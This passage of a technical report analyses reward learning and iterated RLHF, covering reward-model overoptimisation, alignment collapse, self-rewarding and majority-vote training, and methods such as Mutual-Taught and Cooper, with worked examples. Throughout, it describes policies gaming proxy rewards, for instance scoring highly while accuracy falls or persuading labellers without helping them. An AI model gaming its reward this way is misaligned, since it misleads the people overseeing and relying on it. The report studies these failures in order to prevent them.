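On average, the added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for −Φ(start). Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In the fork example, setting Φ to ln 4 at the library and zero elsewhere, with γ = 1, turns the reward for reaching the library into the reward for turning right. The average over next states depends on the environment, so two rewards that have the same best policy in one environment can have different best policies in another.

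Zeng and colleagues tested this by learning rewards on a simulated four-legged robot and using them to train policies on a version with different dynamics. Policies trained on the true reward scored 320, compared with 188 for their learned reward, 156 for f-IRL's and −1 for IQ-Learn's. IQ-Learn imitates well in its original environment. For this test, they restricted their reward to depend only on states, which in the fork example would rule out a reward for turning right. That restriction helps when people care about outcomes, but it would misrepresent a driver who also cares about not braking hard.

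Wrong assumptions about how rational the demonstrator is can also bias the inferred reward. Suppose people choose an option with reward r with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where a larger λ means more random choices. Someone chooses carefully when spending money (λ = 0.5) and hastily when short of time (λ = 2). If the better of two options is worth 1 more in both settings, the person picks it 88% of the time when spending money and 62% of the time when short of time. With more demonstrations, a learner that assumes λ = 1 throughout converges to gaps of 2 and 0.5, and wrongly concludes that the money decision matters four times as much.

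The usual reply is that other data can narrow the set of possible rewards. In the fork example, the developer could watch the same person after the buildings swap places, or ask people to compare turning left to the library with turning right to the bakery, a pair that never occurs in the original environment. Either would distinguish between the two explanations, though comparisons still determine rewards only up to a constant.

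Comparisons can also reveal that a demonstrator's behaviour differs from their judgement. Suppose people take a small reward now in 80 of 100 demonstrations, but prefer a larger reward tomorrow in 80 of 100 comparisons. If joint fitting gives each record equal weight, it produces a policy that chooses each option half the time, which matches neither source. The likelihood does not measure which source better reflects what people want, so the developer has to decide.

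Comparisons also do not protect against a wrong model of the environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that cannot see the full state and must estimate it with an imperfect model. Its error bounds separate the statistical error from an irreducible bias due to the wrong model.

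## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Demonstrations show the behaviour a policy should aim for, so they stay relevant however much the policy changes. But comparisons cover only answers that some policy has already generated, so iterated RLHF collects new comparisons and refits the reward model in every round.

### Why a reward model fitted once fails

Suppose people care only about how much detail an answer contains. Call this amount y, and let the true reward be 4y − y², which rises to 4 at y = 2 and then falls as answers become tedious. The first policy writes answers with y between 0 and 1, where more detail is always better. Fitting a simple reward model, r(y) = w·y, to many comparisons between answers at y = 0 and y = 1 gives w = 3, because the true rewards there are 0 and 3. The fitted model predicts those comparisons perfectly.

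Training the policy on this model increases y. The table gives the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy at y = 0. This is y²/2, the value for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are y apart.

| Detail y | KL divergence | Learned reward 3y | True reward 4y − y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | −12 |

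Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward, and the score that stands for true preferences the gold reward. Beyond y = 2, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. A KL penalty of strength λ stops the policy at y = 3/λ. This is the right stopping point, y = 2, only if λ = 1.5, and researchers cannot infer that value from the original comparisons.

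*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the general case by writing the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Each training step raises their sum, so the policy gains as much from a larger error as from a better answer. The errors also tend to grow during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of such answers.

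### From one batch of comparisons to many

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and added no new ones later. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons in this test came from the game's true score, so human mistakes can't explain the failure.

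Their standard method collected comparisons from the labeller throughout training, at a rate that roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early on and still left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the failure develops in language models. They replaced human labellers with a gold reward model, fitted proxy reward models to its labels, and optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score eventually fell.

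Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise or lower the gold score, although the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Larger policies performed better and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

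Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the whole procedure. According to Wolf and colleagues, they were the first to use iterated RLHF to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a lack of data there. A weak policy rarely writes excellent answers, so people rarely get to compare two of them until the policy improves. Bai and colleagues started each round of policy training from the same supervised model.

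### The algorithm line by line

The version that Wolf and colleagues give starts with a set of prompts, a supervised model (a language model already trained to imitate demonstrations) and an initial network for the reward model. Round k then goes as follows:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the previous round's policy, or from the supervised model in round one.
2. Ask the labellers which answer they prefer.
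3. Store the answers and choices as dataset k.
4. Combine datasets 1 to k into one training set. The options are to use only the latest, to pool them all, or to sample from each so that the total size stays constant.
5. Fit a new reward model to this set, beginning from the same initial network in every round.
6. Combine the reward models fitted so far into one reward. The options are the latest model alone, the mean of all the models' scores, the lowest of their scores, or a single network with averaged weights.
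7. Choose the policy to start from, which can be the supervised model, the last policy, or a blend of weights.
8. Train that policy on the combined reward with a KL penalty.

Steps 1 to 6 are the inference step of the loop, and steps 7 and 8 are the fitting step. The blend in step 7 follows the rule

start(k) = (1 − η) · start(k−1) + η · policy(k−1),

applied to the networks' weights. With η = 1 each round continues from the last policy, and with η = 0 it never leaves the supervised model.

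### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues compared these options using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million and 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter model replaced human labellers and supplied the gold scores. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for each configuration, except one that had four seeds.

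They set λ to 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200, the penalty subtracts just 0.02 from the reward, so it did little to restrain the policy. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest they allowed, a KL divergence of 200 means the trained policy gives each token about 2.2 times its original probability on average.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL divergence and turned negative beyond a KL of about 200. When each round of policy training started from the supervised model, the gold score stayed positive beyond that point by the fourth round, with every method of combining the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

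Pooling all the comparisons gave the best gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from every round did slightly better than using only the latest data. By round four, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons and the others held 1,000 each, so this ordering suggests that the amount of data mattered more than its variety. The experiment did not include a reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the first policy's answers, which would have separated the value of more data from the value of newer data.

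Combining reward models was less useful than combining data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did no better overall than using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, taking the mean or lowest score from the 160-million-parameter models came close to the results of combining data.

The choice of starting policy made a large difference. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust option. When each round continued from the last policy, the mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The policy had overoptimised early and its answers had become less varied, which limited later rounds. Blending weights improved the average result in each round but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

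Starting each round from the last policy also weakens the KL penalty if the penalty measures distance from that policy. Suppose two answers begin with equal probability, the reward gap between them is ln 4, and λ = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by four, so its probability rises from 50% to 80% after one round, 94% after two, and 98% after three. If the reward doesn't change, k rounds with penalty λ have the same effect as one round with penalty λ/k.

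### Measuring the distance between reward models

Average scores can hide errors at the top of the scale, where they do the most harm in policy training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores on 2,000 new instructions. They first rescaled both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, because multiplying rewards by a positive constant or adding one to them does not change which policy scores higher. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

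average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g),

where p and p′ are proxy scores, g and g′ are gold scores, and k measures how close two scores are. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), for example, k is 1 for equal scores and nearly 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are the same, scores are as close across the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose half the proxy scores are −1 and half are 1, while 90% of the gold scores are −1/3 and 10% are 3. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, but only the gold scores distinguish a few excellent answers from the rest. The squared MMD between the two sets is about 0.28.

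In every round of the experiment, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, with the fastest rise in the first round. The reward models therefore still became unreliable as the policy moved away from the latest data, but more slowly in later rounds.

However, a low MMD doesn't prove that two reward models agree. If the proxy scores answer A at 1 and answer B at −1, and the gold model does the reverse, both produce the same set of scores and the MMD is zero. Ruling this out requires gold scores for the policy's own answers, which Wolf and colleagues also reported.

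### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated labeller always gives the same label to the same pair, whereas human labellers can tire, change their minds and disagree with one another. The 7-billion-parameter model that provides the labels also provides the gold score used to judge the final result. If a policy learned to write answers that this model overrates, the labels would favour those answers and the gold score would rise. With human labellers, the equivalent failure would be a policy that persuades them without helping them, and this set-up could not detect that failure.

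The small scale could make overoptimisation look either milder or worse than it would be with larger models. A stronger policy may discover exploits that one with 410 million parameters can't, but the reward models were about 44 to 100 times smaller than the labeller they had to imitate, so some of the remaining overoptimisation may reflect their size. Four rounds are also too few to rule out overoptimisation getting worse again later. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining doesn't rule this out either, because it requires the data to change smoothly with the reward model, and a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it.

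### When retraining settles on the wrong policy

A retraining loop can close the gap between proxy and gold rewards and still end with a poor policy. In the example about detail, suppose each round compares the policy's answers with reference answers at y = 0. The true reward difference is 4y − y², so the refitted weight is w = 4 − y. With λ = 0.25, the best policy for this reward model is at y = w/λ = 4w.

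If each round moves the policy all the way there, y goes from 1 to 12 to −32 and the loop diverges. Moving a tenth of the way gives a different picture:

| Round | Detail y | Refitted w | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 1.35 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.08 | 3.14 |
| Limit | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.56 |

At the limit, the reward model scores the policy's answers at 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56, which equals their true reward, and another round changes nothing. But answers with y = 1.78 would have a true reward of 3.95 and a smaller KL penalty. The loop doesn't find them because policy training treats w as fixed, even though raising y lowers w at the next refit.

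A policy that took the refit into account would maximise (4 − y)·y − λy²/2. The slope of this expression is

(w − λy) − y.

The part in brackets is the ordinary policy gradient. The extra −y is the effect of y on the refitted w (−1) times the effect of w on the reward (y). Setting the whole slope to zero gives y = 1.78. Since (4 − y)·y is the true reward, accounting for the refit makes the policy optimise what people want.

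Gauthier and colleagues derive the extra term, which they call parameter steering, for general reward models. They treat iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates a follower's response. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. The reward that a foresighted policy would maximise is

proxy reward + G · (influence of the answer).

An answer's influence is how the reward model's parameters would shift if that answer had slightly more weight in the training data, and G is the average effect of those parameters on the policy's reward. Training the reward model on an answer it overrates lowers that answer's score, so the extra term generally penalizes overrated answers.

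When policy training omits this term, the result is what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. For a linear reward model and a true reward with a single peak, they prove that an idealised version of the loop converges to a point past the best one on its path, much as y converges to 3.2. The general derivation assumes that the reward model's loss always has a single, well-curved minimum. In their test with a small neural network, this assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints they examined.

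### Correcting the policy's reward

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds a multiple of the steering term to the policy's reward. Computing the term exactly would mean inverting a matrix with one row and column for every parameter of the reward model. A cheaper version, for a reward model fitted by squared error, adds

−(proxy reward − true reward) · (size of the score's gradient)².

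This needs the true reward, which developers do not have. The lookahead version replaces it with the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. If the latest refit lowered the score, the previous score was probably too high.

The correction in the lookahead version can slow the approach to a bad fixed point but can't remove that point. Once the loop has settled, successive reward models are the same, so the correction is zero. In the example, y = 3.2 therefore remains a fixed point.

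In a simulation where the policy chose ten numbers and the true reward had a single peak, ordinary training first moved the policy towards the peak and then away from it. The correction that used the true reward brought the policy close to the peak.

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight short answers, and they trained it on the highest-scoring one. A judge model then compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The table gives results against standard iterated RLHF.

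| Correction | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The comparison in the first row is uneven because the correction could query the labeller about every candidate answer and standard RLHF could not. The labeller was a frozen copy of the original Llama model, and it chose whichever answer had the higher probability under that model. Querying it therefore favours answers close to the original model's, so the gain may come partly from keeping the policy nearer to that model, as a stronger KL penalty would.

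The lookahead result comes from the fairer test, but it is weak evidence. Its p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided one. Each method was trained only once, so the test does not account for differences between training runs. The comparison covers only the final policies, so it does not show whether standard training made the language model worse over time.

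### Does retraining cure overoptimisation or cause it?

Wolf and colleagues concluded that retraining reduces overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues concluded that the standard loop can reinforce the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues agree with Gauthier and colleagues, writing in their survey that policies and evaluators often end up with the same blind spots.

The two experiments differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement. The best configuration in the study by Wolf and colleagues pooled all past comparisons and restarted the policy in each round. In the ten-number simulation, the policy continued from where it was, and the reward model trained only on the latest 50 outputs. When Gauthier and colleagues varied this set-up, keeping the latest 500 outputs did not reliably prevent collapse, but keeping every output brought ordinary training close to the best point.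 Enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 units each to 256 had the same effect. Wolf and colleagues, in turn, saw lasting failure when they continued from the last policy instead of restarting.

These results suggest that the missing steering term alone doesn't explain collapse, since standard training omits it in every configuration. If a reward model can represent the true reward and has enough data to learn it, training on one more answer doesn't change its scores, so the steering term is zero. The term matters when the reward model is too simple or has lost its earlier data. Human preferences for chatbot answers are complicated, so even large reward models may be too simple to represent them fully.

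### Online and iterative DPO

DPO can use the same kind of loop. Standard (offline) DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that another model wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the online version. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The updated policy then writes new answers for the next step. Iterative DPO does the same in larger rounds. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the same rule for pairing a car's possible trajectories.

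Recent results favour training on new answers from the current model over training on a fixed set. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on records of people's conversations with chatbots. Online DPO with this reward model clearly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while offline DPO barely did. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO consistently beat the supervised model more often than offline DPO did. Because writing and labelling new answers every round is expensive, the paper also proposes an offline method meant to capture some of the benefit.

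*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which DPO with periodic rounds could outperform fully online DPO when the reference model was updated more often. Updating the reference also lets the policy drift further, for the same reason that continuing from the last policy does in RLHF.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists avoiding distribution shift as an advantage of online DPO. This is true of the policy's training pairs, but a fixed reward model still faces distribution shift as the policy changes. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers can even magnify the reward model's errors. Suppose eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors. The highest and lowest scores will on average be about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and the DPO loss will treat this difference as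 a real preference. Training therefore still requires new outside labels, from people or from a refitted reward model. If the policy grades its own answers instead, the loop becomes self-rewarding training.

### Choosing what to keep and how far to move

Keeping all past comparisons is the best-supported default, since both Wolf and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues found that it helped. An old comparison remains evidence about its two answers even if the policy no longer writes anything like them. Without the old comparisons, a refitted reward model may no longer penalize an earlier exploit, and the policy can return to it. Pooling requires moderately more computation but no additional labels. Over four equal rounds, it means fitting to ten batches in total instead of four. Old comparisons can mislead if people's preferences have since changed, and they can take up the capacity of a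 small reward model. Ackermann and colleagues (2025) address the shift between old and new answers by weighting the data when they fit the reward model.

The latest reward model is usually enough when it is trained on pooled data. Taking the lowest of several models' scores offers some protection, because an answer then needs a high score from every model. However, this also penalises improvements that older models never learned to recognise, and it requires running every model throughout policy training. The evidence for combining models comes mainly from the 160-million-parameter reward models.

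Restarting from the supervised model is safer when a developer can't be sure that the last policy is sound. But each round must then relearn earlier improvements, which limits how far the policy can get. Continuing from the last policy, or from a blend of the two, saves that work but carries over any exploits the policy has learned. Continuing this way makes more sense with a large reward model, early stopping and a KL penalty that still measures distance from the original supervised model.

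Short rounds of policy training require more frequent labelling than long ones, but they keep the policy near answers that people have compared and rely less on the reward model's guesses. No single KL limit suits every project, because the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. A developer can instead collect a few comparisons during policy training to check whether the reward model is still accurate. If it predicts that people will prefer the new answers to the old ones 80% of the time, but they do so only 55% of the time, the policy has already moved too far for that reward model.

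## Training on targets the model produces itself

Retraining a reward model on new human comparisons is slow and expensive. Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), uses the model's own grades instead. Given a second prompt, the model grades its own answers, and DPO then trains it on pairs of higher- and lower-graded answers.

This can help if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a later variant, Meta-Rewarding, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own answers. The win rate rose from 23.1% to 34.2% after one round, 36.4% after two and 37.5% after three. Shi and colleagues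 had first trained the model on judgements written by GPT-4o, so these gains did not come from the model's own judgement alone.

### Each round sharpens the favourite answer

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy:

r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x).

The next policy maximises this reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ, measured from the current policy. The formula for the best policy under such an objective then gives

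π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(log π_t(y|x)/λ) = π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/λ).

With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose an old model answers the question about South Africa's president with "Jacob Zuma" 50% of the time, "Cyril Ramaphosa" 30% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. The last column gives 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer.

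| Round | Zuma | Ramaphosa | Don't know | 1/favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.02 |

The probability of the correct answer, Ramaphosa, falls almost to zero. If the first two probabilities had been swapped at the start, the same update would have made the model almost always right. A stronger penalty only delays the outcome. With λ = 10, the exponent is 1.1, and about seven rounds have the same effect as one round with λ = 1.

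Answers tied for the highest probability stay tied under the exact update, but the tie is unstable. If there are only two answers, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, six rounds change these to 0.93 and 0.07. Sampling noise can therefore determine which of two almost equally likely answers the model ends up giving.

Measuring the KL penalty from the original policy can stop the runaway. The log-odds between two answers then follow

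new log-odds = original log-odds + current log-odds/λ.

This is the scalar loop from the start of the report with c = 1/λ. For λ = 2 it is a contraction, and the probabilities in the example converge to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which still favour the wrong answer. For λ of 1 or less, the log-odds grow without limit.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy when the model's favourite answer is usually right. Suppose the correct answer is the favourite on 70% of questions, and has a probability of 0.6 on each of them. On the other 30%, another answer is the favourite and the correct one has a probability of 0.2. The model starts out correct 48% of the time. Once it always gives its favourite, it is correct 70% of the time, although it has learned no new facts. Choosing the most common of many answers sampled from the original model would give the same result.

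### What the convergence theorem covers

The theory tracks the policy condition number κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the policy's most probable answer. κ is close to 1 when the policy puts almost all its probability on one answer to each prompt, but it can be very large for long answers. If the most probable token at each step has probability 0.9, a 100-token answer made of these tokens has probability 0.9^100, and the inverse of that is about 38,000.

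A large κ makes a single round unreliable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that, for some hard problem, any self-rewarding algorithm trained on n samples fails on a share of prompts of at least order

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

ignoring logarithmic factors in n and κ₀. Here κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. Failure means that the new policy gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. If κ₀ is 38,000, reliable success on such a problem requires far more than 38,000 samples.

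The threshold of one half comes from greedy decoding, which builds an answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has two equally probable continuations, while B has only one. The most probable answer starts with B and has probability 0.4, but greedy decoding chooses A and ends with an answer of probability 0.3. Greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer when that answer has a probability above one half.

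For T rounds, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The constant c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its most likely response on any prompt. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the next most likely. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides the second term in the brackets by about 3.3, so dependence on the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

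The definitions limit how much this decay can matter. Because c also covers the starting policy, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first. With c = 0.01, the bracket is at most 20 after one round and never falls below 10. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Proving that training can recover from a very poor start would require a version of the theorem in which c excludes the starting policy.

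The theorem also requires a small regularisation parameter, of order 1/√n. The paper treats this parameter as 1/λ in its training objective but as λ in the loss. Treating it as λ fits the proof sketch, where a larger value adds to the error. With n = 10,000, λ could then be about 0.01 and the exponent about 101, so one exact round would give the favourite nearly all the probability.

The theorem also assumes that the best policy for each objective lies within the class of policies being trained, and that the confidence c and the margin γ stay above zero in every round. The exact squaring update keeps both above zero, but a neural network trained on samples might not.

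None of these assumptions links the favourite to the truth or to what people prefer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* defines the optimal response as the one with the highest probability under the policy itself, and describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The result therefore concerns the model's certainty. It also covers log-probability rewards, whereas Yuan and colleagues used grades that the model writes in response to a prompt. The paper justifies using log-probability rewards by citing experiments in which they outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks, as one would expect where the favourite is usually correct.

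### Majority votes and models that supervise each other

For questions with short final answers, a model can produce labels by voting. TTRL (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) samples several solutions, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every solution that reaches it. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop for a single question, with all incorrect answers grouped into one. In this setting, training takes the model's probability of being correct to 1 if it starts above one half, and to 0 if it starts below.

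For example, a model that is correct 40% of the time produces a correct majority in only about 25% of votes with 11 samples. Training on these votes therefore usually reinforces the error, which makes the next vote worse. With several wrong answers, the accuracy needed to win the vote can be lower than one half, since 40% is enough if two wrong answers have 30% each.

In Co-RL, two models with separate weights each sample solutions to the same questions, and each model's majority answer becomes the label for the other. Yang and colleagues prove that, with equal learning rates, both models converge to the correct answer if their starting probabilities of being correct add up to more than 1, and to the wrong answer if they add up to less than 1.

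| Starting chance of being correct | Trained on own votes | Trained on each other's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | one right, one wrong | both right |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | one right, one wrong | both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | both wrong | both wrong |

Yang and colleagues use the first row to show how complementary strengths can help. If one model starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.2 on half the questions, and the roles are reversed on the other half, each model ends up right on half the questions when it trains on its own votes, but on all of them when the two supervise each other. The second row follows from the same theorem, but there the pairing makes one model lose a correct answer it would otherwise have kept. When the models disagree, both end up with the more confident model's answer, so Co-RL gains accuracy only if the model that is right tends to be the more confident one.

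In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models from different families on maths problems without using the answers, and gave one model in each pair rephrased questions. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks in maths, coding and science.

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Co-RL | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
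| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL scored higher than training on the correct answers in all four cases, but this doesn't show that votes are better labels than correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead comes from GPQA, a science test very different from the training problems, where Co-RL scored 31.3% and training on correct answers scored 24.2%. Across the other six benchmarks, training on correct answers scored 0.7 points higher on average, and it scored higher on all three maths tests.

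The stronger evidence concerns stability. With prolonged training, the models trained on their own votes collapsed, and Co-RL finished about 22 percentage points ahead on the MATH-500 benchmark for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a test with images, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own votes lowered its average score from 51.9% to 48.0% on one dataset, while Co-RL raised it to 54.4%. Co-RL trains two models, which doubles the computation, but it still did better when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

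The benefit depended on how often the models disagreed. One model can correct the other when exactly one of them is right, which before training was the case on 29% to 31% of problems for pairs from different families and 19% to 25% for pairs from the same family. Across 12 runs, those with lower final agreement tended to have larger gains over self-voting (correlation 0.88). A weaker partner can still help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 55.8% when the smaller model was a fixed teacher.

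### Refitting the reward model without new labels

Mutual-Taught, the method of Shi and colleagues, keeps a separate reward model and updates it without collecting new human comparisons. One round has two steps:

1. The policy goes through a round of iterative DPO, in which the current reward model ranks its answers.
2. The new policy and the old one answer the same prompts, and the reward model trains on pairs in which the new policy's answer counts as preferred.

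The second step assumes that policy training improved the answers. In the earlier example, the true reward for an amount of detail y is 4y − y², and the reward model is w·y. If the policy moves from y = 2 to y = 3, the true reward falls from 4 to 3. People would usually prefer the old answer, and fitting their choices would give w = −1. Mutual-Taught labels the new answer as preferred every time, so the loss keeps falling as w increases, and the refitted model rewards detail even more strongly.

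Shi and colleagues use two checks to limit this risk. They save the policy every 50 training steps and keep the version that most often beats the old policy on 2,000 prompts, stopping the loop if that version's win rate is below 60%. They also discard a pair if the previous reward model scores the new answer lower by at least one standard deviation of its scores. Both checks use the previous reward model, which scores y = 3 above y = 2 in the example with r = 3y, so neither would detect the mistake.

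Mutual-Taught raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval-2 from 23.1% to 38.4% after one policy update and to 54.1% after two. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% after three updates. Mutual-Taught also raised its reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

The updated reward model also helped a policy that had not produced the training pairs. Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 46.8% when trained with it, compared with 42.0% with the original. However, all these win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and two updates are too few to show much about a long run. Shi and colleagues warn that the policy may overoptimise if the loop continues without limit.

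### Which of these loops are EM

Shi and colleagues model Mutual-Taught on EM. They treat the ideal distribution of answers as hidden, call policy training the E-step and reward fitting the M-step, and claim that the method converges under certain conditions. EM is reliable because both of its steps raise the same lower bound on the likelihood of fixed data, but the two steps as Shi and colleagues run them lack this property.

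Mutual-Taught trains the policy by lowering a DPO loss on pairs of responses ranked by the current reward model. It then fits the reward model by raising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of a different set of pairs, labeled according to which response came from the newer policy. The next round replaces both sets, so likelihoods from successive rounds cannot be compared.

A loop can train on its own answers and still be EM if a fixed outside check decides which ones to keep. Suppose a program accepts or rejects each solution to a maths problem. The observed event is that a solution passes, and the hidden variable is the solution itself. The likelihood is the policy's chance of passing:

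Σ_y π(y|x) · pass(y), where pass(y) is 1 or 0.

The inference step samples solutions and keeps those that pass the check. The kept solutions are samples from the hidden variable's distribution, conditional on passing. The fitting step then trains the policy on them. ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2024) is a method of this kind. With enough samples and a fit that improves on the current policy, no round can lower the log probability of passing, summed over prompts. This guarantee covers only the probability of passing, so a faulty check would still reward faulty solutions.

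Self-rewarding with log-probabilities also has a quantity that improves in every exact round, the probability of the policy's most likely answer. But this probability measures the policy's certainty and is computed without any observed data. Majority voting has no fixed likelihood either, because it replaces its labels whenever the votes change.

### A reward model tied to reference answers

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updates the policy and the reward model together on maths problems with known answers. It builds on the high precision but lower recall of Math-Verify, a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with the reference. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions Math-Verify accepted were correct (96% precision), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions because it often failed to recognise answers in unusual formats.

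At each training step in Cooper, the policy writes 16 solutions, and a reward model that is also given the reference answer scores them. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy. To update the reward model, Cooper picks one solution that Math-Verify marks correct and has another language model rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

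Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with two other methods, one using Math-Verify's verdicts directly as the reward and the other using a fixed reward model. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
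| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for the fixed reward model with Qwen. This doesn't match the average of the five scores it lists, but both averages indicate that the policy collapsed. Around step 120, the average training reward jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. The policy had found answers that the reward model scored too highly. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed close to 89.7%.

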